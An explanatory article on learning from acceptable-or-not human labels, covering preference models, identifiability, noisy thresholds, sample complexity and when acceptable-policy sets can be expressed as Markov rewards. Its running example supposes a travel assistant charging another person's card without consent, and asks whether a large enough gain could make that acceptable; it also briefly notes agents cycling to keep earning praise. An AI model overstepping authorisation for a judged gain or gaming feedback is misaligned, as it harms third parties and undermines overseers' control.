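# Learning what is permissible from acceptable-or-not human labels

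## What does an acceptable-or-not label say, and how does it differ from a preference?

In learning from acceptability labels, a human overseer trains an AI system by looking at one piece of its behaviour at a time and marking it acceptable or unacceptable. The piece may be a single action, a written response, or a trajectory (a whole sequence of situations and actions). This is one of several techniques that rely on human judgement because designers can rarely write down in advance everything a system should aim for. In the best-known of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the overseer usually sees two outputs and picks the better one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that these pairwise choices have become so common that many people treat RLHF as another name for learning from preferences.

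### States, actions and rewards

Research on both kinds of label starts from the same model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent, which is the system that acts, is in a state $s_t$: a description of its situation that includes whatever bears on its choice. It takes an action $a_t$ from those open to it, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step with a number. The return adds up these scores over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

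$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A constrained decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the expected total cost. In its simplest form, the problem that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

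If $\epsilon$ equals the lowest possible cost, commonly zero, the constraint is hard and every trajectory must satisfy it. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the constraint soft, so the agent may sometimes incur a high cost as long as the average stays within the limit. Language-model researchers use the same form. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes training a model to maximise a learned helpfulness score while keeping the expected value of a learned harm score at or below a threshold.

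Reward learning means inferring the reward function from what people do or say. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats the reward function as a function from trajectories to numbers, and infers it from demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even the moment somebody switches a robot off. It models each of these as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people choose options with higher reward exponentially more often. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch this way.

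### Five ways to book a trip

Suppose an AI assistant must book a colleague's trip, and has five options:

- A: a direct flight within budget
- B: a flight with a stop
- C: a slow train
- D: a first-class flight, which the assistant charges to another person's card without asking
- E: booking nothing

The overseer allows A, B and C and disallows D and E. The request is the only state and the episode ends after one action, so an option's return equals its reward. Below, "value" means this reward.

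The same overseer could instead have given preference labels, such as "A is better than B". Both kinds of label have two possible values, which causes some confusion in the literature. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses the term "binary human feedback" for choices between pairs. Metz and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between absolute feedback, which concerns one target, and relative feedback, which compares two or more.

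The standard model of preference labels is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring $a$ to $b$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. To fit the model, a learner finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out two limits. Real choices may not follow any such set of scores, and then the fitted model is only the closest approximation. Even when the model is right, adding the same constant to every score leaves all its predictions unchanged.

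That second limit means that preference labels have no zero point. Suppose the overseer compares all ten pairs of travel options and ranks them A, B, C, D, E. The line between acceptable and unacceptable could fall in any of six places in this ranking, from "all five are fine" to "none is". The acceptability labels place the line between C and D, but they don't show how the overseer would order A, B and C, or whether stealing a fare is worse than failing to book.

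The two judgements can also favour different answers in the same pair. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness and separately marked each answer safe or unsafe, so both answers in a pair could be safe or both unsafe. One example in the paper is a question about how to become a serial killer. The fuller, better organised answer ranks above the refusal for helpfulness, but only the refusal is safe.

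A verdict on one option also reveals little about the others. In *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, Kahane and Shackel (2010) criticise experiments that ask people whether an act is "appropriate" for this reason. A person who says yes seems to find the act permissible, but may not think it required, and may either permit or forbid the alternative. Kahane and Shackel suggest asking about both options. If the overseer had labelled only A, the assistant could not tell whether it had to take the direct flight or was merely allowed to. It can tell from the labels on B and C.

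A learner also cannot assume that people would do what they call acceptable. Kahane and Shackel cite an experiment on dilemmas like the one in which pushing a stranger into the path of a runaway trolley would save five people. About 69% of answers called such acts wrong, which suggests that 31% found them permissible, but only 8% said they would do them. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports another experiment, in which 240 participants answered either "is it acceptable to" or "would you do" questions about 24 dilemmas. A close relationship with the victim influenced the choice of action more than the judgement. The wording of the question also affects the judgement. *Moral judgment reloaded* reports that people judged the same kind of transgression more harshly when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

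### What the overseer may mean by "acceptable"

There are at least three standards that the overseer of the travel assistant could have in mind.

One reading of an "acceptable" label is that the option is best or tied for best. Maximising moral theories define a right act in the same way. In the classic version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if it maximises the good. Taken strictly, this allows at most one right act, so Turri, in *Satisficing*, adds that where there are ties, one of the best will do. Some learning algorithms use the same standard. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes policy shaping, which takes "right" to mean that the action is optimal and allows for mistakes by the trainer. If the trainer is correct with probability $C$, and an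 action has collected $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the agent gives it the weight $C^{\Delta}/(C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta})$. With $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$, the weight is about 0.94.

Alternatively, the overseer may mean that the option is good enough, so that its value $v(a)$ reaches some threshold $\theta$. An acceptability label is then a comparison with something that is not one of the available options. Jeon and colleagues treat reward and punishment this way, reading a +1 as a choice of what the robot did over what the human had expected it to do, and a −1 as the reverse. Dai and colleagues do something similar when training their model of harm. They imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, give it a harm score of zero, and treat every "unsafe" label as a judgement that the real response is more harmful than the imaginary one.

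The threshold for what people accept can change. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green cells. The dog was scripted to behave badly, passably or well for two rounds, then take the passable route in the third, avoiding the green cells but going the long way round. Participants rated each step between −50 and 50. The first step of the third round received an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if passably and −10.8 if well. The step and its alternatives were the same in all three groups, so it was equally close to optimal in each, and it broke no rule about green cells. A standard that changes with the dog's past performance fits the results much better than a fixed one. However, the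 participants were giving treats and scoldings to teach the dog, and an overseer asked only whether an action is acceptable might apply a steadier standard.

Finally, "acceptable" may mean that the option breaks no rule. Deontology ordinarily uses this language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes it as a kind of theory about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Logicians distinguish several senses of "permits"; here it means that nothing forbids the option. Instructions to annotators often take this form. Dai and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which trains its cost model directly on safe and unsafe labels, marks as unsafe every response with information that could cause harm or help someone break the law, whatever the user's intent.

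All three standards fit the overseer's five labels. The table gives one set of numbers for each of the two standards that depend on value. In both sets, D brings a benefit of 12 from first-class travel, and the overseer subtracts 10 for the misuse of the card.

| Option | Label | Value, if acceptable means tied for best | Value, if acceptable means good enough (threshold 4) | Rule the option breaks |
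|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct flight | acceptable | 10 | 10 | none |
| B, flight with a stop | acceptable | 10 | 7 | none |
| C, slow train | acceptable | 10 | 5 | none |
| D, first class on another's card | unacceptable | 2 | 2 | never charge a card without its holder's consent |
| E, no booking | unacceptable | 0 | 0 | carry out the booking |

The tied-for-best column describes an overseer who only cares that the colleague arrives at a reasonable price, and is indifferent between plane and train. An overseer with the good-enough numbers likes the direct flight twice as much as the train but would accept either. Rules that only prohibit things would not explain the label on E, since an assistant could obey every prohibition by booking nothing. The overseer must also have a positive duty in mind.

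### The same offence for a larger gain

In another option, D\*, the assistant again charges another person's card without asking, but this time it buys the last seat on an early flight, and the colleague arrives in time to close a sale that every other option would miss. If the benefit is 40 instead of 12, with the same deduction of 10 for the card, D\* has a value of 30.

An overseer who takes "acceptable" to mean "good enough" allows D\*, because 30 is far above the threshold of 4. One who takes it to mean "tied for best" allows only D\*, because A, B and C, which were previously acceptable, now fall short of the best. One who takes it to mean "breaks no rule" rejects both D and D\*, regardless of the size of the sale.

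The verdict under the good-enough standard depends on how much the overseer subtracts for the card, and the five labels give little information about that amount. Call the deduction $h$. The label on D requires $12 - h < 4$, so $h$ must be greater than 8. D\* is acceptable if $40 - h \ge 4$, which means $h$ is at most 36. An overseer with a deduction of 10 and one with a deduction of 50 would give identical labels to A, B, C, D and E, but opposite labels to D\*. Under some theories of value, no finite deduction is large enough for the offence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a form of consequentialism that ranks violations of rights above all other losses, so that no amount of happiness can justify one. People who hold this view would reject D\* while still reasoning entirely about outcomes.

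Rules can also have exceptions. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, use "constraints" for moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good, and they note that some deontologists would override them, especially if that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. A missed sale is not a catastrophe, so D\* would probably stay forbidden on that view too. But a restriction that can be overridden when the stakes are high enough is weaker than a constraint in the sense of a limit that no amount of reward can offset.

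### What a learner may infer

A learner that sees only the five labels has to assume one of these standards before it can draw conclusions. If the labels pick out the best options, the learner may conclude that the overseer values A, B and C equally, and so may send the colleague by slow train. If they pick out options that are good enough, it may conclude only that A, B and C reach the threshold and that D and E do not, so it can still look for further evidence that the overseer prefers the direct flight. If the labels mark broken rules, they carry no information about the relative value of the options. The learner can instead look for the feature that made D unacceptable, and avoid that feature however much there is to gain. It could still pick the wrong feature, because a ban on first-class travel would explain the label on D just as well as a ban on unauthorised charges, but would permit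 D\* if the last seat were in economy.

Some algorithms treat the label itself as the reward, +1 for a good action and −1 for a bad one. MacGlashan and colleagues report that this often produces unintended cycles of behaviour that keep earning praise. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of research on human trainers was to recognise that their feedback is not a reward in the technical sense. Other algorithms treat the signal as a mark of the optimal action or as a measure of improvement on current behaviour, but these interpretations carry risks too. Zhang and colleagues, who compare all three, cite simulations by MacGlashan and colleagues in which whether such algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback was of the kind they assumed. The travel assistant's assumption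 about the labels determines whether it may book D\*, because the overseer has never labelled that option and the five existing labels are compatible with either answer.

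## How much of a person's values can be recovered from accept and reject labels?

Whether more labels of the same kind could settle the case of D\* depends on whether the answer is identifiable. Something about the overseer's values is identifiable if unlimited data, together with a correct model of how the overseer labels, would leave only one possibility. If several possibilities would still remain, more labels cannot distinguish between them.

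### Counting the rankings that fit

Five options have 5! = 120 strict rankings, meaning orders from best to worst without ties. Suppose the overseer accepts A, B and C because they are good enough, rejects D and E because they are not, and makes no mistakes. Then A, B and C must all rank above D and E, but each group can be in any order, which leaves 3! × 2! = 12 rankings. In general, if the overseer accepts $k$ of $n$ options, $k!\,(n-k)!$ rankings fit the labels. The labels therefore rule out the most rankings when the overseer accepts about half of the options, and none when the overseer accepts all of them.

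Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, and the line between acceptable and unacceptable can fall in six places, which gives 120 × 6 = 720 combinations. The five labels leave 12 of these, comparisons of all ten pairs leave 6, and only one fits both. A learner that already has the ranking can find the line with at most three labels by getting a label for the middle option first, then for the middle of the part that remains.

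If "acceptable" means that an option breaks no rule, the labels rule out none of the 120 possible rankings, because the overseer might like D best and still forbid it. If it means tied for best, A, B and C share first place, and the labels leave open only how D and E compare. The labels reveal more of the ranking under this standard than under "good enough", but only because it assumes that the overseer is indifferent between all acceptable options.

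Even a complete ranking may be too little to act on, because the learner also needs to know how large the gaps between outcomes are. Suppose the assistant could buy a standby ticket with a 60% chance of the direct flight and a 40% chance of no trip. With the values used earlier for "good enough", the flight is worth 10 and no trip is worth 0, so the ticket is worth 6 on average, which beats the slow train at 5. If the train were worth 6.5, the ranking and all five labels would stay the same, but the assistant should choose the train. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a similar gamble in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to prove that error-free comparisons of outcomes cannot always identify the best policy.

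### What other kinds of data identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to compare sources of data. It treats each source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function $R$ into data $f(R)$. If two reward functions produce the same data, no learner can tell them apart. This ambiguity matters only if the two would lead to different results in use. The data are sufficient for a purpose $g$, such as computing an optimal policy, if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$.

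The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment. The noisy comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open about the reward function |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | only the rewards of steps that can never happen |
| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | also its scale and, in some environments, how far apart the rewards are |
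| The set of all optimal policies | everything except which actions are optimal in each state |

Skalse and colleagues do not analyse acceptability labels, but the same test applies to them. If "acceptable" means tied for best, labels on every action in every state amount to the set of all optimal policies, which is exactly the information an agent needs to act optimally in the same environment. It may not be enough in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that, where rewards depend on the state an action leads to, such data put no limit on the expected reward of any action whose consequences change. If "acceptable" means good enough, a change in the reward function alters error-free labels only if it moves some labelled behaviour across the threshold.

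Noisy comparisons identify so much partly because they include comparisons with an empty stretch of behaviour, whose return is zero. Preferring a step to an empty stretch is in effect the same as accepting the step with a threshold of zero.

### What noisy labels add

It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. Noise can make acceptability labels more informative in the same way. Suppose the overseer accepts option $x$ with probability

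$$P(\text{accept } x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x)-\tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $u(x)$ is the option's value, $\tau$ is the threshold, and a larger $\beta$ means noisier labels. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, build a model of this kind. They treat a rating as a comparison with a fictitious item whose score is the threshold, and they learn that score along with the others.

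The logarithm of the odds of acceptance, or log-odds, is then

$$L(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{accept } x)}{1-P(\text{accept } x)} = \frac{u(x)-\tau}{\beta}$$

With unlimited labels, the learner can recover every acceptance rate, and so every $L(x)$. Because $\tau$ and $\beta$ are unknown, this determines the values only up to a shift and a positive scale. That is enough to compare the gaps between values. The sign of $L(x)$ also shows which side of the threshold an option is on.

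For the travel options, with a threshold of 4 and $\beta = 2$, the model gives these rates:

| Option | Value | Acceptance rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct flight | 10 | 95% | 3.0 |
| B, flight with a stop | 7 | 82% | 1.5 |
| C, slow train | 5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| D, first class on another's card | 2 | 27% | −1.0 |
| E, no booking | 0 | 12% | −2.0 |

The log-odds alone show that the train lies exactly halfway between the direct flight and no booking, so the assistant can tell that a 60% chance of the flight is better than the train. The rates also give information about D\*, which error-free labels did not. In this model, an overseer who subtracts 10 for the misuse of the card accepts D 27% of the time, and one who subtracts 50 accepts it less than once in a billion.

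If the same noise affects comparisons, acceptance rates also predict preferences, because $P(a \succ b) = \sigma(L(a) - L(b))$. For example, two actions with acceptance rates of 0.90 and 0.60 have log-odds of 2.20 and 0.41. The gap is 1.79, so the overseer should prefer the first action about 86% of the time. Two actions with rates of 0.40 and 0.10 have the same gap and the same predicted preference. Comparisons would therefore not distinguish the two pairs, although the overseer usually accepts both actions in the first pair and usually rejects both in the second.

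A learner can lose this difference by converting labels into comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that when each pair consists of a "good" and a "bad" response drawn independently, the Bradley-Terry model gives a response $y$ the score $\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its probabilities among the good and the bad responses. If "good" means accepted, Bayes' rule makes this score equal to $L(y)$ minus the log-odds that a randomly drawn response is acceptable. Subtracting this constant preserves the gaps between responses' scores but loses the threshold for acceptability.

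The threshold also does not determine the zero point of a reward function. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot reveal this change, and neither can acceptability labels on such stretches if the threshold is unknown. For example, every ten-step stretch would gain 20 points, so a threshold 20 points higher would produce the same labels.

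These results depend heavily on the type of noise. If the overseer mislabels every option 10% of the time, each acceptable option is accepted 90% of the time and each unacceptable one 10% of the time. The rates then separate the two groups but don't show how much the overseer values one option over another within a group. Policy shaping has this limitation because it assumes that the trainer is correct with a constant probability. If the overseer is checking for broken rules, an acceptance rate of 60% may mean that the rule is unclear, which is weak evidence of how much the overseer values the option.

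### Where acceptance rates mislead

Acceptance rates provide little information about the relative value of options that the overseer nearly always accepts. With $n$ labels on an option whose acceptance rate is $P$, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is roughly $1/\sqrt{nP(1-P)}$, which grows quickly as $P$ approaches 1. For example, two excellent options with log-odds of 6 and 7 have acceptance rates of 99.75% and 99.91%. To estimate the gap between them with a standard error of one half, the learner needs about 6,000 labels on each option. About 20 direct comparisons would give the same precision, because the overseer prefers the better option only 73% of the time. If the overseer always accepts both options, no number of labels can distinguish them.

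Comparisons have a similar problem when people almost always prefer the same option. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of correcting an obvious spelling mistake in a chatbot's answer and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. People would prefer the improved answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the improvements as equally important. Acceptability labels could distinguish them, since an overseer would probably accept the misspelt answer and reject the dangerous one. But the labels would not distinguish dangerous advice from advice that is only just bad enough to reject, unless the overseer sometimes accepted the less harmful advice.

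Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm using only error-free comparisons of responses to the same prompt can always choose the most preferred model. Such comparisons don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs losses on others. They therefore asked people how much they would pay for an improvement, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. This shows that the amounts contain information about strength of preference, though the test favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity being predicted. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts were more tightly bunched than Bradley-Terry noise would imply. This is weaker evidence against the noise formula, because the spread also depends on which pairs people saw.

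A threshold that changes between contexts causes a different error. In a stricter context, the two actions with acceptance rates of 90% and 60% might have rates of 50% and 14%. A learner that assumed a fixed threshold would wrongly estimate that both had become worse. The gap in log-odds is still 1.79, so the predicted preference is still 86%, but the learner can recover only differences between actions in the same context. The threshold may have shifted in this way for the virtual dog described earlier, whose trainers rated the same step differently depending on its past behaviour. A threshold might also depend on which other options are available.

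Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse such shifts for numerical scores. They assume that the average score for action $a$ in context $x$ is

$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x)$$

where the learner can represent $f$, but $b$ may be any function of the context. One method fits the scores directly, and the other fits differences between the scores of two actions in the same context. When the learner chooses from a finite set of functions, the error bound for direct fitting contains a term for the shift that does not disappear as data accumulate. Taking differences removes it. With functions that are linear in known features, neither method always wins. Differences still remove the bias, but they can make the estimates noisier if the features that matter vary little between actions in the same context.

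Lee and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, because subtracting acceptance rates does not remove the shift. In the example, the two actions' acceptance rates differ by 30 percentage points in the lenient context and 36 in the strict one. The learner has to subtract log-odds instead, which requires either repeated labels or a model that pools similar actions.

The most serious error comes from mistaking disagreement between people for weak preference. An acceptance rate of 60% may come from one overseer who wavers, or from a crowd in which 60% always accept and 40% always refuse. Suppose that 90% of a crowd accepts one action, 60% accepts another, and nobody ever wavers. If everyone shares the same values and only their thresholds differ, everyone prefers the first action, and the prediction of 86% is too low. If their values differ too, anywhere from 30% to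 100% could prefer the first. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish wavering from disagreement, and asking them to compare the two actions would test the prediction.

Comparisons collected from many people have this problem too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that comparisons cannot identify exactly which option gives people the greatest total welfare, because they do not show how strongly each person feels. The paper also cites a proof that, when each person contributes one comparison, every rule for choosing a policy loses some welfare in the worst case.

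### How many labels a ranking takes

*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) calculates how much labelling it takes to rank items when people share the same values but have different thresholds. Each item has a score between 0 and 1, and each person accepts, without mistakes, every item whose score exceeds their own threshold. One person can split the items into only two groups, however many labels they give. To separate two neighbouring items, the learner must find somebody whose threshold lies between their scores, and it cannot know a person's threshold in advance.

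If scores and thresholds are random, two items may be so close that hardly anybody's threshold separates them. Villemaud and colleagues prove that the expected number of people needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even for a small set of items. A ranking that is correct for all but a few of $n$ items takes on the order of $n^2$ people, while sorting by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 people versus about 660 comparisons. A rougher ranking takes far fewer people. If their number grows in proportion to the number of items, the learner can place each item within a roughly constant distance of its true rank. More people are needed if few thresholds fall where most of the scores lie.

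Villemaud and colleagues expect noise to make ranking even harder, which is plausible when each person labels an item only once. But if an overseer's mistakes follow the noisy threshold model, that overseer's labels alone could, in principle, be enough to rank every item, provided they label each one many times independently. Fageot and colleagues consider it unrealistic to collect several independent ratings of the same item from the same user, so this may be hard to do in practice.

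Fageot and colleagues' own simulations suggest using both ratings and comparisons. With 100 items, randomly chosen queries and the same budget use per query, ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mixture recovered the scores about equally well. The researchers then made three changes: errors on the best items counted most, a comparison used eight times as much of the labelling budget as a yes-or-no rating, and the ratings came first and determined which promising items to compare. In one version, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Performance hardly changed as long as each kind received at least a tenth of the budget. The ratings located the good items using little of the budget, and the comparisons put them in order. However, the labellers were simulated and could rate the same item as often as needed.

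Combining comparisons with acceptability labels can help even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot, using both leaves less uncertainty than using either alone. Comparisons and acceptability labels meet this condition, since comparisons order the options within each group and labels locate the threshold.

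Coarse answers can sometimes be more useful than detailed ones. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) studies comparisons in which people also say how strongly they prefer an item. It proves that discarding the strength can make a simple counting method find the right ranking faster. In the paper's model, though, the stated strength does not depend on how far apart the two items are, so it adds only noise. The result therefore does not show that acceptability labels are better than comparisons, or that real statements of strength are useless.

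### Finding an acceptable action without the values

An agent that only has to do something acceptable needs far less information than one that has to recover a ranking. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question and never sees a wrong one. Many answers may be correct, and the learner has to produce only one. It knows a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible definitions of "correct", one of which is true. After $m$ demonstrations, its error is at most on the order of

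$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

Because of the logarithm, even a million candidate definitions contribute only about 14. The bound does not depend on the number of correct answers. Standard imitation can fail in this setting because it fits the probability that the demonstrator gives each answer, which means learning the demonstrator's habits as well as what is correct.

Joshi and colleagues' guarantee weakens if the demonstrator sometimes gives poor answers, and the error may then shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) shows that the learner can regain the faster rate with any demonstrator by offering two or more answers.

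*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses both accepted and rejected responses. A base model writes $k$ responses to each prompt, and the overseer labels every one. For a new prompt, the learner must choose an acceptable response from $k$ new ones. The base model writes an acceptable response with probability at least $\gamma$, a fixed number. If $\gamma$ is one half, eight responses include an acceptable one at least 97.5% of the time.

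Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes choose an acceptable response even when it cannot predict all the labels. Suppose that every prompt has two possible responses. The overseer always accepts the first, but the verdict on the second varies between prompts without any pattern, so no learner can predict it for a new prompt. A learner can still choose the first response whenever it is available. If only the second is available, the learner can choose that, since it must be acceptable if any available response is. A learner that fits a function to the labels and picks a response the function scores highly may choose wrongly.

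What matters is how many choices between an acceptable and an unacceptable response the possible reward functions leave undecided. Hanneke and colleagues call their measure the alignment dimension, $d$. It is the largest number of response pairs for which every way of choosing one acceptable and one unacceptable response from each pair fits some possible reward function. They prove that learning is possible if and only if $d$ is finite. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of labelled sets needed is about

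$$\frac{k^2}{\epsilon}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed probability of choosing an unacceptable response and $\delta$ is the probability that training fails to achieve this. The proof assumes error-free labels and a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one.

The method learns from pairs with one accepted and one rejected response, and ignores pairs in which both have the same label. It then holds a tournament between the candidates. If travel options A, B and C are acceptable, D and E are not, and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly, then A, B and C each beat both D and E. Each of the three wins at least two contests, while D and E can each win at most one, against the other. The winner is therefore acceptable, but the results among A, B and C are arbitrary, so the assistant may book the slow train every time.

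## Can every set of acceptable behaviours be written as a reward function?

An overseer may sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable in a way that no reward function can reproduce. A learner that looks for a reward function will then misclassify some behaviour, however many labels it has. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied when this happens. They were testing the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. One kind of goal they consider is a "set of acceptable policies", where the overseer divides all the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

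Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the starting state. Abel and colleagues give two standards for when a reward function expresses such a set:

- **Equal:** every acceptable policy has the highest possible value, and every unacceptable policy has a lower one.
- **Range:** every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable policy, but the acceptable ones may differ in value.

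The equal standard applies the "tied for best" reading of a label to whole policies, and the range standard applies the "good enough" reading. Any reward function that meets the equal standard also meets the range standard. Both standards require the reward to be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step.

### An either-or task

Suppose the travel assistant now books an outward and a return flight, and can choose economy (action 1) or first class (action 2) for each. The state records only which flight it is booking. The four deterministic policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is the class of the outward flight. The colleague has a voucher for one free upgrade, and the overseer wants the assistant to use it but not to pay for first class. Policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, but 11 wastes the voucher and 22 costs too much. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version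 of this task, in which the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

The assistant books both flights whatever classes it chooses, so a policy's value is the reward for its outward ticket plus the reward for its return ticket. Policies 11 and 22 together include each of the four possible tickets once, and so do 12 and 21. Therefore

$$V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21)$$

If 12 and 21 both had higher values than 11 and 22, the right side would be larger than the left. So no reward function can meet even the range standard. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the return-flight rewards by the same factor on both sides.

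If actions affect which states the agent visits, the two sums may differ, but Abel and colleagues state that the task remains inexpressible whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor. This follows from the policy improvement theorem. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every starting point. A single change turns 12 into 11 or 22, both of which are supposed to be worse, so 12 must be optimal. The same is true of 21. Both actions are therefore optimal in both states, so 11 and 22 are optimal too.

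Now suppose the overseer doesn't mind if the voucher goes to waste, so 11, 12 and 21 are all acceptable. A reward of 1 for each economy ticket and 0 for each first-class ticket gives 11 a value of 2, 12 and 21 a value of 1, and 22 a value of 0. This meets the range standard. No reward can meet the equal standard, because if the three acceptable policies all had value $v$, the equation would give 22 the value $2v - v = v$ as well. The drawback of the range standard is that an assistant that maximises this reward never uses the voucher, although the overseer expressed no preference for economy.

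### Why the reward function fails

Abel and colleagues also give an example in which the overseer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can separate the two, but this seems a less serious failure, because both policies always lead to the same behaviour. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, think such cases show a weakness in defining goals as behaviour. If a goal is a list of policies, the agent has little to work out beyond following one of them. They instead define goals as preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

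The voucher task can't be written as a Markov reward under this definition either. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences between histories, including gambles over them, have a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, so the step can weaken or remove the preference but can't reverse it. In the voucher task, the flight out does reverse the preference, because first class is the better choice for the return after an economy flight out but the worse choice after a first-class one.

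Without the fifth axiom, a reward function still exists, but it may depend on the entire history. For the travel assistant, it would be enough for the state to also record whether the voucher is still unused, but the designer would have to know in advance that this was the part of the history that mattered.

### Testing whether a reward function exists

Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that there is none. It uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards:

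$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. If the environment is known, these are fixed numbers and only the rewards are unknown. For the equal standard, the algorithm has four steps:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
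2. Compute $\rho_\pi$ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value at least $\epsilon$ lower.
4. Use linear programming to find rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If $\epsilon$ can be greater than zero, these rewards express the set. Otherwise no reward function does.

For the voucher task, the fringe is 11 and 22. Step 3 requires $V(11) + \epsilon \le V(12)$ and $V(22) + \epsilon \le V(21)$. Adding these inequalities and using the earlier equation gives $2\epsilon \le 0$, so the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

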